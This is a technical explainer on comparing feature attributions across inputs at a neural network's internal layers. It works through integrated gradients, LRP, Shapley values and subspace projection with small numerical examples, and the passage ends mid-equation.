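# Comparing feature attributions across inputs at a neural network's internal layers

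## Why attributions for different inputs are hard to compare

A feature attribution is a set of scores that divides credit for one output of a model among the parts of one input. If a neural network labels a photograph "waxwing", an attribution gives each pixel a number for how far it raised or lowered the score of that label. Researchers use these numbers to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence. Because each attribution covers only one input, researchers have to compare many attributions to support any claim about how a model behaves in general. The scores for two photographs have no common meaning unless researchers define one, because the same pixel may show a wing in the first and sky in the second.

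### Layers, channels and positions

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to them, such as replacing negative values with zero. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. As a list, they form an activation vector, and the layer's activation space is the set of all activation vectors it could produce.

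An image network runs the same detectors, called channels, at every position in the picture. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an online article on visualising networks, depicts the resulting activations as a cube with two axes for position and one for channel. The last layer of detectors in ResNet-34, a common image network, has 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid of positions, which makes 100,352 activations per image. Language models have a similar layout, in which the positions are tokens (words or pieces of words) and the same units produce an activation vector at each one.

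Attribution methods differ in how they compute scores. Many start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one number in the network changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Others hide part of the input and run the model again. Nearly all measure contributions against a baseline, a reference value such as zero or the average input. In many methods, the scores add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline, a property called conservation. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution is free of such choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Comparing two inputs therefore requires the same method and baseline for both, since the difference between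 methods may otherwise be larger than the difference between the inputs.

Pixel scores are hard to compare across images because the same pixel position can show different things in different images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 input values, according to *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022), and each gets its own score. People usually view the scores as a heatmap laid over the picture, so they can see that the bright patch covers a beak. A program that compares two lists of scores can match them only by pixel position.

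### Four pixels

A very small network can show the problem. Its inputs are images of four pixels in a row, where an empty pixel is 0, a bright object makes its pixel 1, and a dark object makes its pixel −1. The network has one internal layer with two channels. At each position, the bright channel has activation 1 if the pixel is 1, the dark channel has activation 1 if the pixel is −1, and each is otherwise 0. The output is five times the sum of all the activations. With the empty image as the baseline, each activation of 1 has a gradient of 5 and is 1 above its baseline value, so its attribution score is 5.

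| Image | Attribution to the four pixels | Attribution to the channels (bright, dark) |
|---|---|---|
| Bright object at the left | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Bright object at the right | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (5, 0) |
| Dark object at the left | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 5) |

Cosine similarity is a common way to compare such lists. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The pixel attributions of the two bright objects have a cosine similarity of 0, although the same detector produced the whole output both times. Those of the bright and dark objects at the left have a cosine similarity of 1, although different detectors responded. Channel attributions correct both results, giving 1 for the two bright objects and 0 for the bright and dark ones. Averaging pixel attributions is also misleading here. The mean for the two bright objects is (2.5, 0, 0, 2.5),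 which describes neither image, while the mean channel attribution is (5, 0), which describes both.

That repair required both computing scores at the internal layer and pooling them, which here means summing over positions. Before pooling, the bright channel's scores for the two images of a bright object are (5, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 5), just like the pixel scores. After pooling, both images get 5 in that channel. Pooling the pixel scores directly would give 5 for all three images and lose the difference between bright and dark. Pooling also discards location, which matters for some outputs.

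Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, wanted to group the visual features that a network uses to recognise a bird species. They note that two heatmaps of a white wing patch should count as the same feature whichever way the bird faces, and that comparing the heatmaps pixel by pixel cannot match them. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, similarly argue that if a watermark appears in different corners of different photographs, a method that clusters heatmaps would probably return one cluster per corner, even though the model makes the same mistake each time by relying on the watermark.

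### Why tables escape the problem

Attributions are much easier to compare across inputs when the data come as a table. If the third column is age, it is age in every row, so the third score is always the score for age. The raw rows can still be hard to compare, because one column may be in dollars and another in metres, and any measure of distance has to weigh one unit against the other. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, observe that attribution removes this difficulty too, because the scores are all in the units of the model's output. They used SHAP, a method from game theory that averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. For 2,000 people in a census dataset, they explained a model's predictions of whether each person earned at least $50,000 a year, then clustered the explanations.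 Each cluster contained people whose features had affected the model's prediction in similar ways.

In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026), Banerjee and Raichura apply this approach to data that is not originally tabular. They ask whether an agent, a language model that works through a task by taking many actions, goes about different tasks in the same way. They collected 9,191 attempts at software repairs by six agent systems built on models from 2024 and 2025, and reduced each attempt to twelve named features, including the number of steps, the share of steps that edit a file, the share that hit an error, and the longest run of identical messages. They trained a classifier to predict from these features whether an attempt succeeded, then used SHAP to give each attempt a vector of twelve scores. A system's consistency is the mean cosine similarity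 between the vectors over all pairs of its attempts. A forerunner, *K-SHAP* (2023), groups the recorded actions of anonymous agents, such as traders in a market, by their SHAP values.

GPT-4o solved 25% of its tasks with a consistency of 0.81, while an agent built on the largest Llama model solved 26% with a consistency of 0.07. When Banerjee and Raichura compared only repeated attempts at the same task, the Llama agent's consistency rose to 0.35, so it was more repeatable within a task than across tasks. The same calculation on the standardised features, without SHAP, gave all six systems scores between 0.28 and 0.54.

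The 0.07 comes from attributions that explain the classifier, so it doesn't establish what goes on inside the Llama model. The classifier is also mediocre, scoring 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Banerjee and Raichura did not try another classifier or attribution method, and all the Llama agents ran inside the same supporting software, which could account for part of the gap. SHAP scores are measured relative to the classifier's average prediction, so a different mix of systems would shift that average and every cosine with it. The study does show how simple the comparison becomes once the coordinates have fixed meanings, which in this case came from a list that the researchers wrote themselves.

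### Where shared coordinates could come from

Photographs don't come with a list of named features, but one can be made. Hinns and Martens use a second model to mark named parts of each image, such as eyes, mane and hooves, then record the mean attribution score for each part in a table. They tested this on networks that tell horses from zebras, after stamping watermarks into random corners of some zebra images in the training data. The watermark stood out in the table once about 15% of the zebra images carried one, whereas accuracy barely depended on its presence until the share passed 25%. Scores for the watermark could be compared across images even though its position varied. But the watermark was in the table because Hinns and Martens had put it on the list, and a shortcut that nobody thinks to name would not appear there.

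*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) fixes the coordinates in the input differently, by choosing a dictionary of patterns in advance, for instance short stripes of every angle and size. It rewrites each image as a sum of a few of these patterns plus a remainder, and divides the credit among the patterns. The dictionary is the same for every image and every model, which allows comparisons between networks of different design. However, a stripe at the left and the same stripe at the right are separate entries, so the problem with the four pixels returns unless someone sums the credit over locations.

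The remaining option is to use the network's own coordinates. A layer attribution scores the units or directions of an internal layer instead of the input. Listing these scores, with one number per unit, direction or group of directions, gives the input's attribution vector. These vectors have the same coordinates for every input, so one can average them, cluster them or look for outliers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, rely on such shared coordinates for language models. They score latents, which are directions in activation space picked out by a separately trained network (a sparse autoencoder). Because the latents are the same for every token and every prompt, they can average the scores over both.

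All of this requires each coordinate to play the same role across inputs, which having the same index does not guarantee. Suppose a single channel replaced the two in the small network and had activation 1 for both bright and dark objects. Every image would then get an attribution of 5 to that channel, and every comparison would give a perfect match. Real neurons often behave like this. Schnake and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid internal layers altogether, and add that the layers of two differently built networks do not correspond.

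Deeper layers do not always make attributions easier to compare. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) moved their analysis of an image network from the pixels to its internal layers because later layers should represent a concept in much the same way wherever and however it appears. They then measured how clearly the attributions for one class fell into separate groups at each depth. The groups for "swimming trunks" were clearest at an intermediate layer, but those for "laptop" were clearest at the input. The most distinct laptop group consisted of images of the same computer, rendered from the same angle on a white background. The pixels in these images already lined up, so their attributions could be compared without using an internal layer.

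### Three meanings of "consistent"

People usually compare attributions to find out whether a model treats different inputs consistently. "Consistently" can mean three things, each a stronger claim than the one before.

Two inputs have the same output when the model gives them the same label or answer. Checking this requires no attribution, but it doesn't show why the model gave that answer. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag printed on some of the photographs. The classifier gave tagged and untagged photographs of horses the same correct label for different reasons.

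Two inputs *use the same internal features* when the credit for their outputs goes to the same coordinates in similar proportions. Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, give an example where inputs have the same output but different attributions, though they use tabular data rather than an internal layer. They simulated 1,500 points with ten features and three classes, one of which contained the points whose first two features have opposite signs. A point can belong to that class in two ways, with the first feature positive and the second negative, or the reverse. A plot of the raw data showed no groups, but clustering the SHAP values gave four, two of which matched the two ways of belonging to that class. A finer clustering setting also split another class by a feature of little weight, so the number of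 "reasons" found depends partly on the clustering setting.

Equal attributions for two inputs do not establish that the network goes through the same steps for both. Two networks can agree on every input and be built differently inside, and *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) counts it as a merit of integrated gradients that such networks always get identical input scores. The small network above and its one-channel replacement are such a pair, so their pixel attributions match for every image. Attributions at an internal layer do distinguish these two networks, but they can still miss a difference in the layer before. For example, a channel might become active when either a shape detector or a colour detector in the previous layer does. If one image activates the shape detector and another activates the colour detector, both get the same score at the later channel. Distinguishing the two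 cases requires attributing at the earlier layer as well, or switching off one of the detectors and seeing which image's output changes.

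## Computing an attribution at an internal layer

Researchers designed most attribution methods to score inputs, but many also work at an internal layer. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) apply them there by cutting the network in two. The part before the cut becomes a preprocessing step that turns the input into an activation vector $a$. The part after the cut is a smaller model $f$ that turns $a$ into the output. Attributing $f(a)$ to the entries of $a$ gives a layer attribution for the whole network.

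The output has to be a single number. For a classifier it is usually a logit, the raw score for one class before the network converts its scores to probabilities. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, scored the channels of ResNet-50, an image network, by their contribution to whichever logit was highest for each image. The resulting vectors have the same coordinates, but if the highest logit is "panda" for one image and "spider" for another, their vectors divide up different outputs. To compare the two images with respect to one class, researchers have to use that class's logit for both.

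### Four methods on one example

The product $f(a) = a_1 a_2$ at $a = (2, 3)$, where the output is 6, shows the main differences between methods. It is also realistic, since most current language models multiply pairs of signals inside their layers.

Gradient times activation is the cheapest method. It multiplies each activation's distance from its baseline value $b_j$ by the gradient:

$$s_j = (a_j - b_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}(a)$$

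A forward pass runs the network on the input and gives the activations. A single backward pass then gives the gradients for every unit in every layer. In the example the gradient is (3, 2), so with a baseline of zero the scores are (6, 6). They sum to 12, twice the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, explain the doubling with a theorem of Euler's. If multiplying all the activations by $t$ multiplies the output by $t^k$, these scores sum to $k$ times the output. Each 6 still correctly measures how much the output falls, from 6 to 0, when that activation alone is set to zero. The two effects overlap, so the scores don't split the output between the activations.

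The method also fails where the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $1 - e^{-5a}$, which rises from 0 to about 0.99 as $a$ goes from 0 to 1. The gradient at 1 is only about 0.03, so the method gives almost no credit to the only variable that determines the output.

Integrated gradients corrects both faults by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to $a$:

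$$s_j = (a_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\bigl(b + \alpha(a - b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from zero to (2, 3), the activations are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$ and the gradient is $(3\alpha, 2\alpha)$. The average gradient along the path is therefore (1.5, 1). Multiplying it elementwise by the activations (2, 3) gives attributions of (3, 3), which sum to the output, 6. Conservation holds for any smooth function because the changes in output along a path add up to the total change between its ends.

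In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points. Ten evenly spaced points ending at $a$ would give (3.3, 3.3) here. The sum is 0.6 too high, so the approximation is too coarse. Captum, a software library for attribution, can report this gap for each input. By default it uses 50 points and a more accurate rule for placing them. Melander and colleagues found that using ten points on ResNet-50 took 293 milliseconds per image, compared with 93 for a variant of gradient times activation. On Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, the two methods took about 8 seconds and 0.7 seconds for a text of 128 tokens.

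Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output as the "relevance" of the final unit and works backwards. At each layer it splits the relevance $R_j$ of unit $j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one added to the weighted sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj} + c_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, $c_j$ is a constant called the bias, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps the division stable. If a unit with relevance 6 received 4 from one unit, 1 from another and 1 from its bias, the two units get relevance 4 and 1. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that biases and stabilising terms absorb the remaining relevance, so conservation is only approximate when they are large. For a layer that applies a function to each unit separately, the standard rule, given in *A Close Look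 at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), passes the relevance down unchanged.

Stopping the calculation early gives a layer attribution. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) did this to score attention heads, the components that move information between tokens in a transformer, the usual design for language models. Transformers need extra rules because they multiply activations together and rescale them by amounts that depend on the input. A common solution is to freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values for the current input. This restores conservation but gives no credit to the computations that set the attention weights. For other products, Arora and colleagues halve the gradient through each factor, which gives (3, 3) in the example. With such rules, LRP amounts to multiplying the activations by a modified gradient.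 *Latent Feature Attribution*, a guide to the LXT software library, uses this to compute the relevance at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with one forward and one backward pass.

Shapley values, the scores behind SHAP, use no gradients. At a layer, one starts with all $d$ units at the baseline, switches them to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. Averaging over all $d!$ orderings $\pi$ gives the scores:

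$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_\pi \bigl[v(P_j^\pi \cup \{j\}) - v(P_j^\pi)\bigr]$$

where $P_j^\pi$ is the set of units that come before $j$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the units in $S$ have their actual values. In the product example, whichever activation comes first adds 0 and the other adds 6, so both average 3.

Calculating Shapley values exactly for $d$ units takes $2^d$ evaluations of the model, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 units, so researchers sample orderings of the units instead. Sampling 100 orderings of 512 channels still takes about 51,000 evaluations per input. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) describes a way to find the most important units nearly ten times faster, by continuing to sample only the units whose place in the top group is still uncertain. This method is less useful for comparing whole attribution vectors, because the scores of the units it stops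 sampling remain imprecise.

| Method, with a baseline of zero | Scores | Sum | Cost for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | (6, 6) | 12 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | (3, 3) | 6 | one forward and one backward pass per point, typically 20 to 300 points |
| LRP, halving the gradient at products | (3, 3) | 6 | one forward and one backward pass |
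| Shapley sampling | (3, 3) | 6 | about $d$ forward passes per ordering |

The last three methods don't always agree. For $f(a) = a_1^2 a_2$, whose output at (2, 3) is 12, integrated gradients gives (8, 4) and Shapley values give (6, 6). Both attributions sum to the output, but integrated gradients assigns more to $a_1$ because it is squared.

### The path and the baseline

At an internal layer, integrated gradients can follow more than one natural path. One can draw a straight line between two activation vectors, as above. Alternatively, one can blend gradually from a baseline input to the actual input and let the activations trace whatever curve results. Integrating the gradient along that curve gives the units' conductance:

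$$s_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{d a_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Suppose the input is a single number $x$ that produces activations $a_1 = 2x$ and $a_2 = 3x^2$. At $x = 1$ the activations are again (2, 3), but the conductances are (2, 4) instead of (3, 3). Both pairs sum to the output. The straight line may pass through combinations of activations that no input can produce. The curve consists of activations for blended inputs, but those inputs may be unlike anything in the training data.

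Arora and colleagues also describe a shortcut that multiplies the average gradient along the curve by the total change in the activation. They call its path integral misspecified, though reasonable if the activation changes at a steady rate. In this example, the shortcut gives (2, 3), which sums to 5.

The baseline matters at least as much as the path. Starting the straight line at (2, 0) gives scores of (0, 6), because only the second activation changes. Starting at (1, 1) gives (2, 3), which adds up to the output's rise from 1 to 6. Both sets of scores are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching integrated gradients from a zero baseline to an average baseline changed the sign of most input features' scores.

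At an internal layer, "zero baseline" can mean either that the layer's activations are all zero or that the network's input is zero. Captum takes a baseline input, zero by default, and starts the path from the activations that this input produces, which are usually not zero because of biases.

Another option is to use a contrasting input as the baseline. Arora and colleagues paired phrases such as "The parents" and "The parent", so that the attribution would cover the change from a plural verb to a singular one. This isolates one distinction well, but each pair has its own baseline. For comparing inputs that have no natural partner, a fixed baseline is easier to interpret because every attribution vector then has the same origin.

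Conservation also requires all information reaching the output to pass through the chosen layer. Many places in a transformer don't meet this requirement, because each block adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, which carries earlier information past the block. Melander and colleagues found that removing all of one block's attention units from an image transformer, or all the units of the block's other main component, usually lowered performance by only about 10%. Scores for those units therefore cannot account for the whole output, but scores for the residual stream after the block can, since everything passes through it.

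### The case for integrated gradients between layers

A post by an AI safety organisation on the forum LessWrong, Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, subtitled "Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method", argues for the straight line from general requirements, or axioms. It concerns the attribution of an activation in one layer to the activations in an earlier layer, but the same reasoning applies when the later quantity is the model's output. The post starts with four common axioms:

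- Implementation invariance: if two networks compute the same function of the earlier layer, the scores are the same in both.
- Completeness: this is another name for conservation.
- Sensitivity: an activation that has no effect on the later value gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two values are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Gradient times activation fails completeness, as the product shows. Many paths other than the straight line also give attributions that satisfy all four axioms, so Apollo Research adds a fifth, consistency under changes of coordinates. Neurons are only one set of axes for activation space. If one rotates the axes so that the first points from the baseline to the activation vector, the vector differs from the baseline only along that axis, which should then get all of the attribution.

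Integrated gradients along the straight line meets this requirement because the path never leaves the first axis, but a curved path can violate it. In the product example, if the axes are rotated so that the first points along (2, 3) and the second is perpendicular to it, the straight line gives the first axis 6 and the second 0. Conductance along the curve from the previous example gives about 6.38 and −0.38, so a direction in which the activation vector has no component gets a negative score. Even under the fifth axiom, the scores still depend on the axes, since the same output splits as (3, 3) between the original neurons and as (6, 0) between the rotated axes.

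The claim that only integrated gradients satisfies all five axioms relies on an older theorem from economics, under which only path methods and weighted averages of them satisfy the first four. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) found that the theorem covers a different class of functions from the ones neural networks compute, and that the uniqueness claim is false for networks. Integrated gradients still satisfies the axioms, but they don't make it the only acceptable choice.

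One commenter on the post rejects completeness. The commenter sees no sensible way to make the scores add up, and thinks the gradient near the baseline should not matter because the baseline is far from anything the network normally computes. A reply defends completeness as a way to normalise the scores, arguing that without some bound they hardly count as attributions. The product example supports part of each position. No single removal changes the output by 3, so the overlapping scores of 6 are better for predicting the effect of switching off a unit, but comparing shares of credit across inputs requires scores that add up.

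Removing one activation, by setting it to its baseline and running the model again, is faster than computing integrated gradients. For a whole layer of $d$ units and one output, removing each unit in turn takes $d$ forward passes, while integrated gradients takes one forward and one backward pass per integration point, however many units there are. With 512 channels and 50 points, integrated gradients is usually faster. The advantage grows when researchers want the effect of every unit in one layer on every unit in the next, which takes about $d^2$ forward passes by removal.

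In a third exchange, a commenter suggests that explaining individual inputs in detail may be more useful than averaging over many. The reply is that, for a single input, the direction that mattered in the layer is trivially the direction of its activation vector. This follows from the fifth axiom. Treating every activation vector as its own feature would explain nothing about how the network generalises, so researchers have to look for a small set of directions that the network reuses across many inputs.

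### How much the choice of method matters

Rao and colleagues tested how much of the apparent difference between methods comes from applying them at different layers. They tiled four photographs into a two-by-two grid and measured the fraction of the positive attribution for one photograph's class that fell on that photograph. Attribution spread evenly across the grid would score 0.25. They used older image classifiers, mainly VGG19 and ResNet152, and chose photographs that the classifier labelled with at least 99% confidence.

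At the input, integrated gradients and gradient times input put nearly as much credit outside the correct photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM, which researchers usually apply at the last layer that still has positions, seemed to locate the photograph far better. But the first two methods did about as well as Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied them at that same layer. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage came from the easier task of explaining only the last few steps of the network.

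Some differences between methods remained. RISE, which hides random parts of the image, did poorly at every layer. Grad-CAM did poorly at most layers before the last. LRP did well at every layer under one set of rules but poorly at the input under others. Rao and colleagues suspect that the successful rules largely ignored negative contributions inside the network, so the scores at the input mostly reflected those at the final layer.

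A stricter version of the test gave each photograph its own classifier, whose output the other three photographs could not affect. Grad-CAM still assigned attribution to a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner, because it averages the gradients over positions before multiplying them by the activations. This is a reason to compute attribution vectors by multiplying at each position before pooling.

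The agreement at the last layer is not very surprising, because in ResNet152 only an average over positions and one linear step separate that layer from the logits. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so gradient times activation and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give identical results. The methods may still disagree at a middle layer, where many nonlinear steps remain. The grid test also measures only where the attribution falls in the image, so two methods could both place it on the right photograph but divide it differently among channels.

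The choice of attribution method can change which inputs look alike. Suppose $f(a) = a_1 a_2 + a_3$ and two inputs have activations (2, 3, 6) and (2, 3, 0). Gradient times activation gives (6, 6, 6) and (6, 6, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.82. Integrated gradients from zero gives (3, 3, 6) and (3, 3, 0), with a similarity of 0.58. The first similarity is higher because gradient times activation doubles the credit for the product, which is the same for both inputs, but not the credit for $a_3$, which differs.

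Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only if the methods share a baseline, a path and a definition of an absent feature. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide it among the same units. The next steps are to compare the baselines and the treatment of absent features, and then to estimate the numerical error by rerunning each method with more points or samples. A difference should count as a disagreement only if it remains after these checks. They also cite a theorem that no attribution method can satisfy every property on a short list of reasonable ones, so better software alone will not make the methods agree.

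### What happens before the layer

A layer attribution leaves out how the input produced the activations, as in the earlier example of the shape and colour detectors. Rao and colleagues describe a resulting trade-off, in which attributions close to the output tend to be clearer but explain only a small part of the network, while attributions close to the input explain more of it but are often noisy.

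Melander and colleagues show how to put the missing part back. They compute a table with one row for each pixel and one column for each unit. In its simplest form, the entry for pixel $i$ and unit $j$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

where $x'_i$ is the pixel's baseline value. Adding up a column gives that unit's contribution, and adding up a row gives the ordinary attribution for that pixel. A layer attribution keeps only the column totals, so two images can have the same totals although different pixels supplied them. Filling in the whole table with integrated gradients is expensive, since the direct approach needs a backward pass for every unit at every point on the path. Melander and colleagues therefore used the simple formula for their visualisations, after choosing the units with integrated gradients.

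*LIG* (2026) computes attributions in smaller steps, applying integrated gradients across each component inside the layers of BERT, an early transformer. It uses the length of the change in each output vector as the measure of that change, then combines the results into paths through a layer. Chaining steps raises the baseline problem again, because the scores add up only if the baseline at one layer produces the baseline at the next. Apollo Research points out that average activations generally fail this condition, since a layer's average output is usually not its output for the average input. Zero fails it for functions such as the sigmoid, which turns 0 into 0.5. Apollo Research concludes that there is not yet a principled way to choose a baseline.

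## Projecting an attribution onto directions in activation space

A layer attribution usually scores neurons, but the features a network detects often lie along other directions in activation space. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann et al., 2022) derives a score for any direction, or for a subspace spanned by several directions, without changing what the network computes.

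### The relevance of a subspace

Let $a$ be the activation vector of a layer with $D$ neurons, and let $c$ be the output's response to each neuron, defined so that neuron $j$ has the score $a_j c_j$. For gradient times activation, $c$ is the gradient. For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, $c$ is the average gradient along the straight line from zero to $a$. For LRP, $c_j$ is the neuron's relevance divided by its activation, $R_j/a_j$, or zero if the neuron is inactive. The product $a_j c_j$ then equals the relevance of every neuron only if inactive neurons get no relevance.

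Chormai and colleagues add a virtual layer that rotates the activation vector onto new axes and then straight back. The new axes are unit vectors at right angles to each other, sorted into groups. The matrix $U_k$ has the axes of group $k$ as its columns, and these span one subspace. The activation's coordinates in that subspace are $h_k = U_k^\top a$, and adding up the parts in all the subspaces rebuilds the original vector:

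$$\sum_k U_k h_k = \sum_k U_k U_k^\top a = a$$

The output is therefore the same as before, but one can now attribute it to the coordinates $h_k$. Changing $h_k$ moves the activation vector along the columns of $U_k$, so by the chain rule the output's response to $h_k$ is $U_k^\top c$. Multiplying each coordinate by its response and adding up within the subspace gives its relevance:

$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

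LRP leads to the same formula. It splits each neuron's relevance $R_j$ among the subspaces in proportion to the part of $a_j$ that each supplies, so subspace $k$ gets $\sum_j (U_k h_k)_j R_j / a_j$. This is the formula above with $c_j = R_j/a_j$.

The proof of conservation takes one line:

$$\sum_k R_k = a^\top \Bigl(\sum_k U_k U_k^\top\Bigr) c = a^\top c = \sum_j a_j c_j$$

The middle step requires the matrices $U_k U_k^\top$ to sum to the identity matrix, which holds when the subspaces are orthogonal and together span the space. If they don't span it, the remaining directions form one more subspace, and the total is correct only if it includes that subspace's relevance.

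The score depends on $U_k$ only through $U_k U_k^\top$, so flipping a direction's sign or rotating the axes within a subspace does not change it. If the columns of $U_k$ are neuron axes, $R_k$ is the sum of those neurons' scores. For a nonzero baseline $b$, $a - b$ replaces $a$. In an image network, researchers apply the formula at every position with the same directions, then pool the results.

Shapley values don't fit this formula, because they depend on the output at many partly switched-off states instead of on a single response vector. Chormai and colleagues therefore compute them for neurons or whole channels, then divide them among the subspaces with the LRP rule. This only approximates the Shapley values of the subspaces. For the earlier function $f(a) = a_1^2 a_2$ at (2, 3), each neuron has a Shapley value of 6, so $c = (3, 2)$. Along the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$,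 the approximation gives 12.5 and −0.5. Computing the Shapley values directly, by switching the two directions on and off, gives 13.75 and −1.75, which also sum to the output, 12.

### Two operations called projection

People use "projecting an attribution" for two different calculations. One can either project the activation vector and attribute the output to the result, as above, or compute the neurons' scores first and then project the list of scores like any other vector.

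Suppose $a = (1, 2)$ and $c = (3, 1)$. The neurons' scores are $(3, 2)$, which sum to 5. Along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the activation is $3/\sqrt2$ and the response is $4/\sqrt2$, so the relevance is 6. Along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the activation is $-1/\sqrt2$ and the response is $2/\sqrt2$, so the relevance is $-1$. Projecting the scores onto the same two directions instead gives $5/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$.

| Operation | Along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | Along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | Sum |
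|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing to the projected activation | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Projecting the neurons' scores | 3.54 | 0.71 | 4.24 |

If the output is exactly $3a_1 + a_2$, removing each component from the activation vector confirms the relevances of 6 and −1. Without its component along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the vector is (−0.5, 0.5) and the output falls from 5 to −1. Without its component along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the vector is (1.5, 1.5) and the output rises to 6. The values 3.54 and 0.71 don't measure the effect of removing either component. They also depend on the arbitrary sign of each direction, since replacing $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ with its opposite turns 0.71 into −0.71 but leaves the relevance at −1.

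A direction can have negative relevance even when both neurons have positive scores, as here. Chormai and colleagues prove that no direction has negative relevance when $c$ is a positive multiple of $a$, because each $R_k$ is then the same multiple of a squared length.

Projecting the scores is still useful for compressing or plotting attribution vectors. A full rotation of the score vectors preserves every distance and cosine similarity between them, so clustering gives the same groups. Attributing to new directions can change which inputs look alike. For example, a second input to a nonlinear network might have $a = (2, 1)$ and $c = (1, 3)$. Its neurons' scores are (2, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the first input's (3, 2). Projecting both score vectors onto the two diagonals leaves the similarity at 0.92, but attributing to the diagonals gives (6, −1) for both inputs,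 a similarity of 1.

The relevances match perfectly even though the first input's activation is negative along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and the output rises in that direction, while the second input's activation is positive and the output falls. The product of activation and slope is the same for both inputs, so the two cases look identical from relevance alone. If opposite ends of a direction stand for different features, researchers have to compare the activations as well.

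### Double counting

If we add a third direction, (1, 0), which is the first neuron's axis, its relevance is 3 (an activation of 1 times a response of 3), and the total becomes 8. Each score is correct by itself. For example, removing the first neuron's activation does lower the linear output by 3. But the two diagonals already span the space, so their scores already include that 3.

For $m$ unit directions $d_i$, the scores add up to

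$$a^\top \Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^m d_i d_i^\top\Bigr) c$$

This equals the true total for every $a$ and $c$ only if the matrix in brackets is the identity. Its diagonal entries sum to $m$, while those of the identity sum to $D$, so no dictionary with more unit directions than dimensions can meet this condition. If the directions are spread evenly, every total is $m/D$ times the true total. For example, adding (0, 1) to the three directions above gives a total of 10, twice the correct value.

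Inflation would do little harm to comparisons if it were uniform, but in real dictionaries it is uneven. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examines a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for DINO, an image network. Most of the dictionary's directions overlap only weakly, but a noticeable fraction form tight clusters. A feature with several near-copies counts several times in every comparison. Suppose two inputs have scores of (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0. If the dictionary has three copies of the first direction, the scores become (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), and the similarity rises to 0.5.

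Dupre la Tour and Mossing apply the single-direction formula to a dictionary of typically two million latents, measuring activations relative to their average. For simplicity, they ignore the autoencoder's encoder, which determines which latents are active. So a latent that the encoder leaves at zero can still score highly because its direction overlaps with that of an active latent. The scores estimate the effect of resetting one direction at a time, which suits the purpose of choosing latents for further tests, but they don't divide the output among the latents.

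To divide it up, one can attribute to the coefficients with which the dictionary rebuilds the activation vector. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activation vector as

$$a = \sum_i z_i v_i + b_0 + e$$

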